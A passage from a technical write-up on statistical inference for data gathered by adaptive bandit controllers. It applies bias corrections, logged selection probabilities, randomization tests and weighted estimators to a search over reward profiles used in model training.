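Up to logarithmic factors, a tied arm's bias is as large as its standard error. A clearly worse arm's bias is on the order of its squared standard error, which is much smaller for the same number of pulls. But a clearly worse arm gets very few pulls, so in a given run its bias, measured in standard errors, shrinks as slowly as a tied arm's. Wang and colleagues regard this small sample as the main obstacle to estimating the arm's value.

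The standardized bias shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, so going from a thousand pulls to a million only divides it by $\sqrt2$. In an example from Wang and colleagues with three tied arms, a reward standard deviation of 0.99 and 1,000 pulls, the formula gives each arm a bias of about a third of a standard error. A one-sided 5% test of whether an arm's mean is below a stated value then has a false-positive rate of 6.8%, and with 10,000 pulls the rate is still 6.6%. A test in the other direction gives too few false positives, and in a two-sided test the leading errors cancel.

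### The trade-off between regret and bias

A designer can reduce the bias by raising $f_t$, but the algorithm then spends more pulls on worse arms. If the worse arms fall short of the best by gaps $\Delta_a$, the regret is approximately

$$\text{Regret}(T)\approx f_T^2\sum_a\frac1{\Delta_a}.$$

The standardized bias is proportional to $1/f_T$, and therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the regret, so halving the bias quadruples the regret. Wang and colleagues prove this for UCB-type rules when at least one arm is worse than the best. The result holds for every arm, except the best arm when there is only one.

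The trade-off matters much less when the arms are nearly equal, because choosing the wrong one then loses little. If the final estimates in the Princeton log were the profiles' true and constant means, choosing among the eight uniformly at random would have lost less than 0.01 per round compared with always using the best. Uniform choice would also have removed the bias from adaptive sampling.

### Near-ties in a reward search

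Small variants of one default tend to score alike because they give the models much the same training signal. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, each alternative changes between one and six of the twelve reward amounts. Carry-over probably made the scores even more similar. The controller used each profile between 8 and 11 times.

The theorem on tied arms does not strictly apply here, because it requires arms to be either exactly tied or separated by a gap that stays fixed as $T$ grows. Wang and colleagues conjecture that arms behave as if tied when their gaps are small compared with $f_T/\sqrt T$. For UCB1 at 80 rounds, that threshold is about 0.33, far above Princeton's spread of 0.017. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the theory concerns long runs and does not cover Thompson sampling, which the Princeton controller used.

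For Thompson sampling, evidence on the size of the bias comes mostly from simulation. In one experiment by Nie and colleagues, with five arms and 100 pulls, at least three of the five averages were below their true means in 67% of repetitions. If the averages were unbiased and their errors independent, this would happen in about half of repetitions.

The downward bias in the Princeton search was probably smaller than these results might suggest, because the controller hardly responded to the scores. With eight profiles and a discount of 0.9, a typical profile had a discounted count of about 1.25, so its draws had a standard deviation of about 0.37. If all eight profiles had equal averages and one then rose by 0.05 by chance, its selection probability would increase from 12.5% to only about 15%. Picking the highest of eight noisy estimates probably caused more error.

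One pattern in the log looks like the downward bias. The medium-abstain profile had both the lowest final average and the fewest uses, and its discounted count of 0.259 implies that the controller had not picked it for at least 13 rounds. The controller may have stopped picking it after unlucky results, before its average could recover. But the profile may also have been worse, or it may have last been tested before the models had finished improving.

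The log is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The theorems don't help either, because they all assume that each arm's mean stays constant, which isn't true in the Princeton search. If scores rise during training for any reason, a profile that the controller chooses more often late in the search gets a higher average just because of the timing. This effect can outweigh the downward bias from adaptive sampling, so when a search keeps training the same models, we can't be sure whether a profile's average is too high or too low.

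## Designing and logging the search so that it can be analysed

An analyst can correct much of the bias from adaptive sampling, but only if the search randomized every choice of reward design and logged the probabilities it used. Drift and carry-over are harder to correct afterward, so the experimenter has to address them in the schedule. The randomization, logging and schedule all have to be planned before the first round.

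### Recording selection probabilities

The most useful numbers to log are every profile's selection probabilities in each round. If the controller picks a profile that had a 10% chance, a weighted estimator (the subject of the next section) can count the profile's score from that round ten times, to make up for similar rounds in which the controller did not pick it.

A Thompson sampling controller does not normally calculate these probabilities, but the designer can estimate them by simulation. Before each round, the software uses the current averages and counts to repeat the full set of eight draws 100,000 times, and records how often each profile has the highest draw. With that many repetitions, an estimated probability of 0.025 has a standard error of about 0.0005.

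Numerical integration gives the same answer when the draws are Gaussian. If profile $a$'s draws have mean $m_a$ and standard deviation $s_a$, its selection probability is the chance that it draws some value $x$ while every other profile draws less:

$$p_a=\int \frac{1}{s_a}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-m_a}{s_a}\right)\prod_{b\neq a}\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-m_b}{s_b}\right)dx.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point.

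The controller should then pick a profile at random using the recorded probabilities, instead of making another set of Thompson draws. That way, the log contains the exact probabilities used for the pick, even if the simulation was slightly inaccurate.

For the Princeton controller, the final averages and discounted counts imply that each profile would have about a 9% to 18% chance of being chosen in an 81st round. The medium-abstain profile has the highest chance even though its average was the lowest, because it also had the lowest discounted count and so its draws varied the most. The paper's two values for $\sigma$ give nearly the same probabilities here, because the averages are almost equal and a larger $\sigma$ widens all the draws by the same factor. The choice of $\sigma$ could matter more in earlier rounds, when the averages may have been further apart.

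A deterministic UCB algorithm has no useful selection probabilities to record. Given the history, it picks one profile with probability 1 and the others with probability 0, and weighting cannot correct for a profile that had no chance of being picked. EXP3 already calculates its probabilities, so the software only has to save them. The fixed opening pass of the Princeton search had the same weakness as UCB. Shuffling its order would have had no downside and would have given every profile an equal chance at each of the first eight positions.

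A few other items are cheap to save and hard to reconstruct.

| Saved for each round | Use |
|---|---|
| The controller's averages, counts and settings, including $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ | Checking the probabilities and rerunning the controller |
| All selection probabilities, written before the pick | Weighted estimates and randomization tests |
| The profile picked, with any crash, restart or manual change | Separating the controller's picks from an engineer's |
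| The model before and after the round | Retesting it, or training copies of it under other profiles |
| The outcome for every problem and answer | Standard errors, and new scores under a different table of principal values |

### Setting a minimum probability

Thompson sampling can make a profile's selection probability so small that the profile never appears again. To prevent this, the designer can mix the bandit with plain randomization. Liang and Bojinov (2023), in *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, call this the Mixture Adaptive Design. In round $t$, the controller picks uniformly at random with probability $\delta_t$ and otherwise follows the bandit. With $K$ profiles, the selection probability becomes

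$$p_t^{\text{mix}}(a)=\frac{\delta_t}{K}+(1-\delta_t)\,p_t(a).$$

This works with any bandit, including UCB, because every profile now has a probability of at least $\delta_t/K$.

With eight profiles and 20% uniform exploration, the minimum selection probability is $0.2/8=0.025$, so the largest weight is $1/0.025=40$. A profile that stays at the minimum would be used only twice in 80 rounds on average, and has a 13% chance of never being used. Its estimate would be unbiased but very noisy, because one score with a weight of 40 counts for as much as half the search. Raising the uniform share to 50% reduces the largest weight to 16 and raises the expected number of uses to five.

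When there is no carry-over, exploring lowers the expected score in each round by $\delta_t$ times the difference between the expected score of the bandit's own choice and that of a uniform pick. With gaps as small as those between Princeton's final estimates, 20% uniform exploration would lower the expected score by less than 0.002 per round.

Liang and Bojinov also allow the uniform share to shrink over time, as long as it shrinks more slowly than $1/t^{1/4}$. They suggest $\delta_t=1/t^{0.24}$ for designers who care most about reward. In a short search this is still a lot of exploration. The share is 35% at round 80 and does not fall below 20% until after round 800, so a constant share is the simpler choice.

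Their simulations ran two arms for 10,000 steps. When the arms differed, intervals based on ordinary Thompson sampling had poor coverage, and many never excluded zero. The mixed design kept its coverage, with intervals nearly as narrow as those from plain randomization, and its average reward approached the bandit's. The method tolerates drift, but it assumes that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Carry-over between rounds violates that assumption.

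### Regret and precision

Exploration improves precision because a comparison is only as good as the data on its less-used arm. Suppose one of two profiles is worse by $\Delta$ and the controller uses it $m$ times. The search loses $\Delta m$ in total. If single scores have standard deviation $s$, the estimated gap has an error of at least about $s/\sqrt m$, however often the controller used the better profile. Therefore

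$$\text{error}\times\sqrt{\text{regret}}\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\times\sqrt{\Delta m}=s\sqrt{\Delta}.$$

The number of uses cancels out, so halving the error quadruples the regret.

*Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* (Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2023) proves that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off. For every combination of a bandit and an estimator, there is some pair of arms for which the product stays above a constant. The paper also gives an algorithm that lets the designer choose the balance. After ruling out an arm, the algorithm keeps pulling it with a probability that shrinks like $1/t^\alpha$. With $\alpha=0$ the estimates are most precise, but regret grows in proportion to the length of the experiment. With $\alpha=1$ regret grows only logarithmically, but the guaranteed bound on the error stops shrinking. In the paper's simulations, UCB had the least regret and equal randomization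 the most stable estimates.

In *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021) simulated experiments like those they had run in three university courses to measure what a designer can lose by ignoring precision. When the two arms had success rates of 45% and 55%, a standard test detected the difference 80% of the time under uniform assignment and 56% of the time under Thompson sampling. When the arms were identical, Thompson sampling raised the false-positive rate from 5% to as much as 13%.

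More recently, *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) proposes three sampling rules for balancing the two goals. Xie, Cao and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, extend the trade-off to bandits that pick a combination of options at once. A reward search would do this if it chose the solver's and the auditor's rewards separately.

Regret in a clinical trial means worse treatment for patients, whereas a round under a poor profile in a reward search uses computing time and may do some damage to the model. A team that wants to compare the profiles and will then train a new model therefore has little reason to minimize regret, and would usually do better to use all the profiles equally. Exploitation makes more sense for a team that will keep the model the search produces.

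### Batches and stopping

A controller that updates after every score changes the selection probabilities in every round. Updating in batches instead keeps the probabilities fixed for several rounds and then revises them all at once. Within a batch, no score influences a later pick, so if there is no carry-over, the batch is an ordinary randomized experiment.

*Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) shows why this helps with near-ties. When two arms have the same mean, Thompson sampling's probabilities do not converge to fixed values, even with very many pulls per batch. The difference between the arms' overall averages then doesn't follow a normal distribution, and the usual confidence intervals can miss the true difference too often. Estimating the difference within each batch and then combining the estimates avoids this problem.

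The proof assumes many pulls per batch, which a single sequence of models can't provide. With four batches of 20 rounds, each of eight profiles would be used an average of 2.5 times per batch. At that size, batching mainly helps by protecting against drift.

The designer should also fix the number of rounds in advance and write down what would justify ending early or discarding a round, such as a hardware failure. Anyone who wants to stop when the evidence looks strong enough needs intervals that hold at every round simultaneously. Liang and Bojinov provide such intervals, but in their simulations the intervals generally became usefully narrow only after more than 1,000 observations, so an 80-round search should run for all 80 rounds.

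### Drift

To see how much timing alone can change the averages, suppose profiles A and B are equally good, and the score under either one rises steadily from 0 to 0.3 over 80 rounds. The controller divides the first 40 rounds equally between them. A is then ahead by luck, so the controller gives it 90% of the last 40 rounds.

| | Rounds 1–40 | Rounds 41–80 | Average over the search |
|---|---|---|---|
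| Expected score under either profile | 0.075 | 0.225 | |
| Uses of A | 20 | 36 | 0.171 |
| Uses of B | 20 | 4 | 0.100 |

A's average is about 0.07 higher than B's, although their profiles are identical. This gap is about four times the range of Princeton's eight final estimates. Comparing A and B within each half removes it, because both have an expected score of 0.075 in the first half and 0.225 in the second. Weighting by the selection probabilities also removes it.

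The comparison within halves works here because the probabilities stayed constant within each half, which is the other advantage of updating in batches. As Zhang, Janson and Murphy point out, the scores may drift from batch to batch as long as the difference between the arms stays the same. If the difference changes, the analyst has to report it separately for each batch.

Smaller blocks give more protection. A designer could divide 80 rounds into ten blocks of eight and use every profile once per block, in random order. With the same rise of 0.3, scores would change by only about 0.03 within a block, and the random order would keep that change from consistently favouring any profile. The controller could still adapt by giving promising profiles extra rounds in later blocks.

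*Non-stationary Experimental Design under Linear Trends* (Simchi-Levi, Wang and Zheng, 2023) considers arms that follow different trends, so the better arm may change. Its design alternates between two arms for an initial period, then switches to a bandit. It estimates both trends from the initial period alone, which discards most of the data. The bandit's later data come mostly from the better arm and would add little about the other, and using them would bring back the bias from adaptive sampling. The design assumes that trends are linear, whereas training scores often level off.

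### Carry-over

Blocks do not remove carry-over, since every round still starts from a model that other profiles have trained. Longer rounds can reduce it because they give each profile more time to replace the effects of earlier ones. In the earlier example, where each round kept 90% of the previous score, the true gap between the two fixed-run values was 0.50. If two copies of a model train under different profiles for $L$ rounds, the gap between them is $0.5\,(1-0.9^L)$, which is 0.05 after one round, 0.33 after ten and 0.45 after 22. But making rounds ten times as long would leave an 80-round search with only eight picks, one per profile.

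The Princeton comparison of schedules, in which the search with the fewest and longest rounds scored best, seems to favor this remedy.

| Rounds | Steps per model in each round | Average uses per profile | Training steps per model in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 150 | 5 | 1,500 |
| 80 | 75 | 10 | 750 |
| 160 | 38 | 20 | 380 |

Agarwal and colleagues tested each final pair of models on 200 held-out problems, with two answers per problem. The 160-round search had stayed at lower scores during training, and they suggest that it may have switched profiles before the models could adapt. They ran each schedule only once, so they describe the result as a diagnostic.

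Even with more seeds, this comparison would not isolate the effect of round length. If the discount stayed at 0.9 per round, the controller's memory covered about four times as much training in the 40-round search as in the 160-round one, as the last column shows. Trying each of the eight profiles once at the start would also take up 20% of a 40-round search but only 5% of a 160-round one. The test measured the quality of the final models, but a schedule can produce a better model while estimating the profiles less accurately, because it uses each profile fewer times.

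Resetting to the same saved model before each round removes both carry-over from earlier profiles and drift from training. The search is then a standard bandit problem, so the usual theorems apply. It estimates the effect of each profile on that one model in one round. The disadvantage is that training never accumulates, so the search does not produce a finished model.

Parallel branches keep more of the original search. At chosen points, the designer copies the current model eight times, trains each copy under a different profile, and tests all the copies on the same problems. The copies share a history, so differences between them come only from the profiles and from chance in training and testing. Training two copies under the same profile shows how large the chance differences are. One set of eight one-round branches uses as much training as eight ordinary rounds, so ten sets would use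 as much as the whole Princeton search, roughly 22 GPU-hours at the rate of its fixed runs. With the same amount of training, the designer could instead run one set of branches for ten rounds each, which would come closer to the fixed-run values but cover only one starting model.

The designer can also use branches to measure how long carry-over lasts, by training two models with different histories under the same profile and counting the rounds until their scores agree. If the scores never agree, no practical round length will be enough to remove carry-over, and the designer will need fresh runs to estimate fixed-run values.

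### Randomization tests

A randomization test asks whether the choice of profiles had any effect on the scores. It needs no assumption about how scores are distributed or how they drift. Bojinov and Shephard base theirs on a "sharp" null hypothesis, which here means that every round's score would have been the same whatever profiles the controller had picked. If so, the recorded scores are also the scores that any other sequence of picks would have produced, and the analyst can simulate other searches exactly:

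1. Before looking at the results, choose a statistic, such as the difference between the highest and lowest profile averages within blocks.
2. Calculate the statistic for the real search.
3. Rerun the controller from the start with new random numbers. After each simulated pick, give it the score that the log contains for that round, whichever profile it picked.
4. Calculate the same statistic for the simulated sequence of picks.
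5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 9,999.
6. Count the simulated searches whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000.

If 180 of the simulated searches match or exceed the real statistic, the p-value is 181/10,000, or about 1.8%. Rejecting the null when the p-value is 5% or less produces false positives at most 5% of the time, even in a short search. Bias from adaptive sampling does not invalidate the test, because the simulated searches have the same bias.

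The test also remains valid under carry-over, but its null hypothesis rules out effects on later scores as well as on the current one. The test could therefore reject even if all the profiles had the same immediate effect and differed only in their effects on later rounds. A rejection does not identify the best profile or directly measure fixed-run values. A large p-value is also weak evidence that profiles don't matter, because differences that are small after one round can become large over a full run. If every round starts from the same saved model, earlier profiles can't affect later scores, and the null hypothesis is simply that the current profile does not affect the current score.

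The test is useless for a deterministic controller such as UCB. With the scores held fixed, UCB makes the same picks in every simulation, so every simulated statistic equals the real one and the p-value is always 1. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) avoids this problem by also shuffling the order of the data and weighting each shuffled version by the probability that the algorithm would have produced it. But shuffling is valid only if scores do not change over time, so this method doesn't work for a UCB search in which the model keeps improving.

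Nair and Janson's weighting method is more useful for comparing two particular profiles, A and B, while allowing the others to differ. To generate each new sequence, the analyst flips a coin to reassign each round that used A or B and leaves the other rounds alone. The sequence's weight is the product of the selection probabilities along it. The p-value is the weight of all sequences whose statistic is at least as large as the real one's, divided by the weight of all sequences, with the real sequence included in both totals. The basic version of the method assumes that each score depends only on the profile used in that round. If earlier profiles can also affect later scores (carry-over), the null hypothesis becomes that swapping A and B in any round would not change the score in that round or any later one.

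A valid test can still have low power. Williams and colleagues tried a test that simulates Thompson sampling in a similar way. It kept the false-positive rate at 5% but detected the difference between success rates of 45% and 55% only 17% of the time. A controller that strongly favors one arm often produces large differences by chance, so a real difference has to be very large to stand out. The Princeton controller spread its picks much more evenly, which should increase power. With the round-by-round scores, an analyst could run the test on that search once for each reported value of $\sigma$, keeping the first eight picks in their original order.

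## Computing confidence intervals from the search log

A randomization test can show that the choice of profile affected the scores, but it does not measure the size of the effect. For that, the analyst needs a confidence interval, either for one profile's mean score or for the difference between two. The standard methods apply to profiles that the analyst named before the search. An interval for whichever profile ranked first needs a further correction.

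Nearly all of these methods assume that each profile has one fixed mean score, with no drift or carry-over. They are easiest to understand under that assumption, but it may not hold when a search keeps training the same models.

### How the ordinary interval fails

The ordinary 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the average's error being normally distributed. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, derives the distribution of this error after a long run of Gaussian Thompson sampling. For an arm that is worse than the best, or is the only best arm, the distribution is normal and the ordinary interval works. For arms that tie for best, the distribution is lopsided, as Han's simulated percentiles show.

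| Percentile of the error, in standard errors | 2.5% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | −1.96 | −1.64 | 0 | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| Two tied arms | −2.57 | −2.20 | −0.22 | 1.57 | 1.90 |
| Three tied arms | −2.52 | −2.19 | −0.30 | 1.50 | 1.84 |
| Six tied arms | −2.51 | −2.17 | −0.37 | 1.44 | 1.78 |

With two tied arms, the ordinary 95% interval covers the true mean only about 90% of the time, based on interpolation between the percentiles. The average falls more than 1.96 standard errors below the true mean in 7% to 8% of runs, instead of 2.5%, and that far above it in about 2%. Coverage is nearly the same with three or six tied arms, and a longer search does not improve it.

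Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause the same problem. Zhang, Janson and Murphy simulated Thompson sampling with 25 batches and found that ordinary intervals contained the true value too rarely when the difference between the two arms was small relative to the noise. For any batch size, some nonzero difference is small enough to make the normal approximation poor. A theorem that guarantees correct coverage in the long run unless the arms tie is therefore little help with 80 rounds and eight similar profiles.

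### Stable and unstable controllers

The ordinary interval's accuracy depends on how predictable the number of pulls is. In 1982 Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei published a condition, now called stability, under which ordinary intervals become correct in long runs. If an algorithm pulls arm $a$ a total of $n_{a,T}$ times in $T$ rounds, stability requires a non-random number $n^*_{a,T}$, growing without limit, such that

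$$\frac{n_{a,T}}{n^*_{a,T}}\to 1\quad\text{in probability as }T\to\infty.$$

Each arm would get nearly the same number of pulls if the whole search were repeated, so its average score behaves almost like an average of a fixed number of scores.

Standard UCB algorithms are stable. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) attributes this to the size of the bonus. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, an arm pulled $n$ times in a search of $T$ pulls gets a bonus of $\sqrt{2\log T/n}$, while chance moves its average by only about $\sqrt{2\log\log T/n}$. At $T=10{,}000$, the bonus is $4.3/\sqrt n$ and the chance variation is about $2.1/\sqrt n$. The bonus depends only on the count, so when it is larger than the chance variation, the algorithm pulls tied arms about equally often.

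Thompson sampling has no such balancing force. With two arms and the same standard deviation, the probability of picking arm 1 next is

$$\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{1/n_1+1/n_2}},$$

where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the current averages and $\Phi$ is the normal-curve area defined earlier. An analyst comparing the two arms would calculate exactly this $z$. When the arms tie, $z$ does not settle down as data accumulate. If it happens to be 1, the controller picks arm 1 with probability 84%, and if it is −1, with probability 16%, even after a million pulls. Halder and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of 10,000 pulls with two identical arms. Arm 1's share of the pulls was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

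Adaptive sampling does less harm when chance determines the favored arm early and most of the data come later. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, consider an experiment that splits its picks evenly between two identical arms at first and then strongly favors the leader. If the even phase is a vanishing share of the experiment, the distribution of the plain average approaches normal as the experiment grows, because nearly all the scores arrive after the leader is chosen and could not have influenced that choice. But if the even phase takes up half the experiment, the distribution never becomes normal, however long the experiment runs.

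Stability also doesn't determine how soon the ordinary interval becomes accurate. Under UCB1, which is stable, a tied arm's bias still shrinks very slowly relative to the standard error. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating that bias from their formula and adding it back. This correction is useful for UCB, which chooses arms deterministically and so provides no selection probabilities for a weighted estimate.

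### Stabilized Thompson sampling

A designer who wants to keep Thompson sampling can make it stable by adding noise to the draws. Halder and colleagues multiply the variance of each draw by a factor $\gamma_T$ that grows slowly with the length of the search. The probability in the two-arm example becomes $\Phi(z/\sqrt{\gamma_T})$, so chance differences between the averages affect the picks less. The analyst can then use the ordinary interval without weighting. In simulations with four arms, two of them tied for best, coverage after 10,000 rounds closely matched every confidence level from 75% to 99%.

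Their proof allows at most two arms to tie for best, which is too restrictive for eight variants of one default. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) extends the proof to any number of tied arms and lets the factor grow as slowly as the designer likes. It also proves stability for a second version, which leaves the noise unchanged and adds a UCB-style bonus, $\sqrt{2\beta_T\log T/n}$, to each draw. Here too $\beta_T$ has to grow without limit, because the bonus must outweigh the randomness of the draws.

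Both versions pull the worse arms more often, which raises the theoretical bound on regret by a factor of at most about $\gamma_T$ or $\beta_T$. In Yan and Zhong's simulations, with three tied arms and three worse ones, regret rose by less than this. They recommend a factor of $(1+\log\log T)^2$, which brought the coverage of 95% intervals close to 95%, whereas coverage under standard Thompson sampling stayed clearly below that. Larger factors improved coverage only slightly and increased regret further. For 80 rounds the recommended factor is about 6, and an arm that leads by one standard error then has a 66% chance of being picked, compared with 84% under standard Thompson sampling.

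None of these proofs covers the discounted controller in the Princeton study. Discounting may stabilize the counts in another way, because lucky scores lose weight as they age, so tied profiles should get equal shares over a very long run. The controller's noise setting also looks high. If the noise in a single round's score had a standard deviation of 0.1, a $\sigma$ of 0.55 would correspond to a variance factor of about 30.

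### Replacing the normal distribution

When a search has already run under standard Thompson sampling, the analyst can use Han's percentiles in place of ±1.96. For one of two tied arms, the 95% interval runs from 1.90 standard errors below the average to 2.57 above it. The formula printed in Han's paper puts the longer side below the average, but the percentiles imply the reverse, since the average tends to be too low. The analyst needs to know whether the arm ties for best and with how many others, though the number of tied arms matters little.

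Simulation can supply the right distribution for other controllers. Bibaut and Kallus describe a procedure for scores of 0 or 1. The analyst takes a candidate set of true means, simulates the whole search many times, and keeps the candidate if the real result looks ordinary among the simulated ones. The kept candidates form the confidence set. This works for any controller and any length of search, but a grid of 20 values for each of eight profiles has about 26 billion points to simulate. Simulating only at the estimated means takes less computation. Praharaj and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Cho and co-authors that also fits a simulator to the log. Their method deliberately estimates the means on the high side, and so far its proof covers only UCB and searches that explore first and then commit to one arm.

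### Weighting by the selection probabilities

Weighting removes the bias from adaptive sampling without any theory about the controller. If the search logged the probability $p_t(a)$ of picking profile $a$ in round $t$, the inverse-probability-weighted (IPW) estimate is

$$\hat\mu_{\text{IPW}}(a)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{p_t(a)}\,y_t,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}$ equals 1 if the controller picked $a$ in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. Given the history, the term for round $t$ is $y_t/p_t(a)$ with probability $p_t(a)$ and 0 the rest of the time, so its expected value is the profile's mean. The sum is then divided by $T$, a fixed number, whereas the plain average divides by the number of uses, which depends on luck. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any controller that gives the profile some chance in every round.

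Weighting makes the error larger and less predictable. In the two-stage simulation by Hadad and colleagues, the experimenter gave 90% of the pulls in the second half to whichever of two identical arms was ahead. A weighted term there has a variance of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of pulling the arm. This variance is 2 in the first half. In the second half, it is 1.1 if the arm was ahead and 10 if it was behind. The standard error after $T$ pulls is therefore about $1.2/\sqrt T$ if the arm was ahead and $2.4/\sqrt T$ if it was behind. Over many repetitions, the estimates mix a narrow distribution with a wide one, which produces more extreme errors than a normal distribution would.

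The weighted estimate also depends on the general level of the scores, because the weights rarely add up to exactly $T$. The augmented version (AIPW) reduces this problem by starting from a prediction and weighting only the surprise:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{AIPW}}(a)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Gamma_t(a),\qquad \Gamma_t(a)=m_t(a)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{p_t(a)}\bigl(y_t-m_t(a)\bigr).$$

The prediction $m_t(a)$ may use anything known before round $t$. A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, because the weighted surprise cancels the prediction's error on average.

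### A log of six rounds

Suppose a search chooses between profiles A and B. A's first score is low, so the controller makes A less likely to be chosen for two rounds. The analyst wants to estimate A's mean score. Until A has a score, the prediction is 0.20, a guess written down before the search. After that, the prediction is the average of A's earlier scores.

| Round | Chance of A | Pick | Score | IPW term | Prediction for A | AIPW term |
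|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | A | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.50 | B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The plain mean of A's three scores is $(0.10+0.30+0.20)/3=0.20$. The IPW terms sum to 1.80, so the IPW estimate is $1.80/6=0.30$. The AIPW terms sum to 1.50, so the AIPW estimate is $1.50/6=0.25$.

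Both weighted estimates are higher than the plain mean, mainly because of round 4. A scored well in that round, when it had only a one in four chance of being chosen, so its score counts four times. This corrects for A being less likely to be chosen after its poor start. But the weights for A's three rounds are 2, 4 and 2, which add up to 8, while the log has only six rounds. As a result, the IPW estimate would have been 0.27 even if A had scored exactly 0.20 every time. The AIPW estimate would then have been 0.20, because every prediction would have been right.

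The standard errors are 0.06 for the plain mean, 0.17 for IPW and 0.12 for AIPW. The plain mean has the smallest standard error, but that figure does not account for its bias. Six rounds are far too few to compute a reliable interval from any of these numbers.

### Weights that keep the variance steady

The AIPW estimate is unbiased but still not always normal, because the variance of its terms depends on the path the probabilities took. If scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and the predictions are good, $\Gamma_t(a)$ has a variance of about $s^2/p_t(a)$. Hadad and colleagues solve this by averaging the same terms with unequal weights $h_t$:

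$$\hat\mu_h(a)=\frac{\sum_t h_t\,\Gamma_t(a)}{\sum_t h_t},\qquad \text{SE}^2=\frac{\sum_t h_t^2\,\bigl(\Gamma_t(a)-\hat\mu_h(a)\bigr)^2}{\bigl(\sum_t h_t\bigr)^2}.$$

The simplest choice is $h_t=\sqrt{p_t(a)}$. Each weighted term then has a variance of about $h_t^2s^2/p_t(a)=s^2$, so the total variance no longer depends on the probabilities the controller chose. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a valid 95% confidence interval in long runs, even if those probabilities never converge. In the six-round log, the weights are 0.71 in the four rounds where A had an even chance and 0.50 in the other two. They give an estimate of 0.22 with a standard error of 0.10.

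These weights reintroduce a small bias because their sum depends on the history, but the bias vanishes as the search gets longer. The method also requires each profile's mean to stay constant and the logged probabilities to shrink more slowly than $1/t$. A fixed minimum probability satisfies the requirement on the probabilities.

Hadad and colleagues also propose "two-point" weights, which give even less weight to rounds in which the profile was unlikely to be chosen. They simulated three arms for up to 100,000 pulls. When the arms differed little or not at all, ordinary intervals contained the true value far too rarely, while both kinds of adaptive weights gave roughly correct coverage. The two-point weights gave narrower intervals for rarely used arms. When the arms differed a lot, the normal approximation still worked for the worst arm, which got only about 50 pulls in the longest runs.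 That is encouraging, but a profile gets only about 10 uses on average in an 80-round search with eight profiles.

To estimate the difference between two profiles, the analyst can subtract one estimate from the other and add their squared standard errors to get the variance. This also requires the ratio of the two estimates' variances to converge. Alternatively, the analyst can calculate $\Gamma_t(A)-\Gamma_t(B)$ in every round and average those differences with a single set of weights. Hadad and colleagues found the first approach more powerful in their simulations, but they note that the second may be more robust when scores drift.

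### Weighted M-estimators

A designer may want more than a mean, such as a model of how a profile affects the chance that the solver's code is correct. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, extend the square-root weights to M-estimators, the large family of methods that choose parameters to make some measure of fit as good as possible. Least squares and logistic regression both belong to it. Each round's contribution to the fit gets the weight

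$$W_t=\sqrt{\frac{\pi(a_t)}{p_t(a_t)}},$$

where $\pi$ is a set of probabilities fixed in advance, such as $1/8$ for each of eight profiles. For a single mean, this amounts to a weighted average of the profile's scores in which each score has a weight of $1/\sqrt{p_t}$. The six-round log gives 0.21 for A.

Their guarantee is uniform, meaning that the same search length, if large enough, gives close to the stated coverage for every problem in a broad class, including those where the arms nearly tie. The ordinary interval lacks this property because, however long the search, some gap between the arms is small enough to make its coverage inaccurate.

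The proof assumes that the potential scores, and any other variables in the model, come from the same distribution in every round. The theorem therefore does not apply if an analyst adds the round number to a regression to handle drift, because the round number does not come from a fixed distribution. The model must also be correctly specified.

### Estimating batch by batch

Batched least squares needs neither selection probabilities nor constant scores. As the batched design keeps the probabilities fixed within a batch, the analyst can calculate the difference between the two profiles' averages, $\hat\Delta_b$, separately for each batch $b$. If the profiles had $n_{A,b}$ and $n_{B,b}$ uses in that batch, the precision of $\hat\Delta_b$ depends on

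$$w_b=\sqrt{\frac{n_{A,b}\,n_{B,b}}{n_{A,b}+n_{B,b}}}.$$

Zhang, Janson and Murphy prove that the standardized differences $w_b(\hat\Delta_b-\Delta)/s$ behave like independent standard normal variables when the batches are large. Adding them up over $B$ batches and solving for $\Delta$ gives the 95% interval

$$\frac{\sum_b w_b\,\hat\Delta_b}{\sum_b w_b}\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{s\sqrt B}{\sum_b w_b}.$$

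In the earlier drift example, profiles A and B had 20 uses each in the first half of the search, then 36 and 4 in the second. The weights for the two halves are 3.16 and 1.90, and the half-width of the interval is $0.55s$, compared with $0.44s$ for an even split throughout. Most of the extra width comes from the lack of data on B, which no estimator can make up for.

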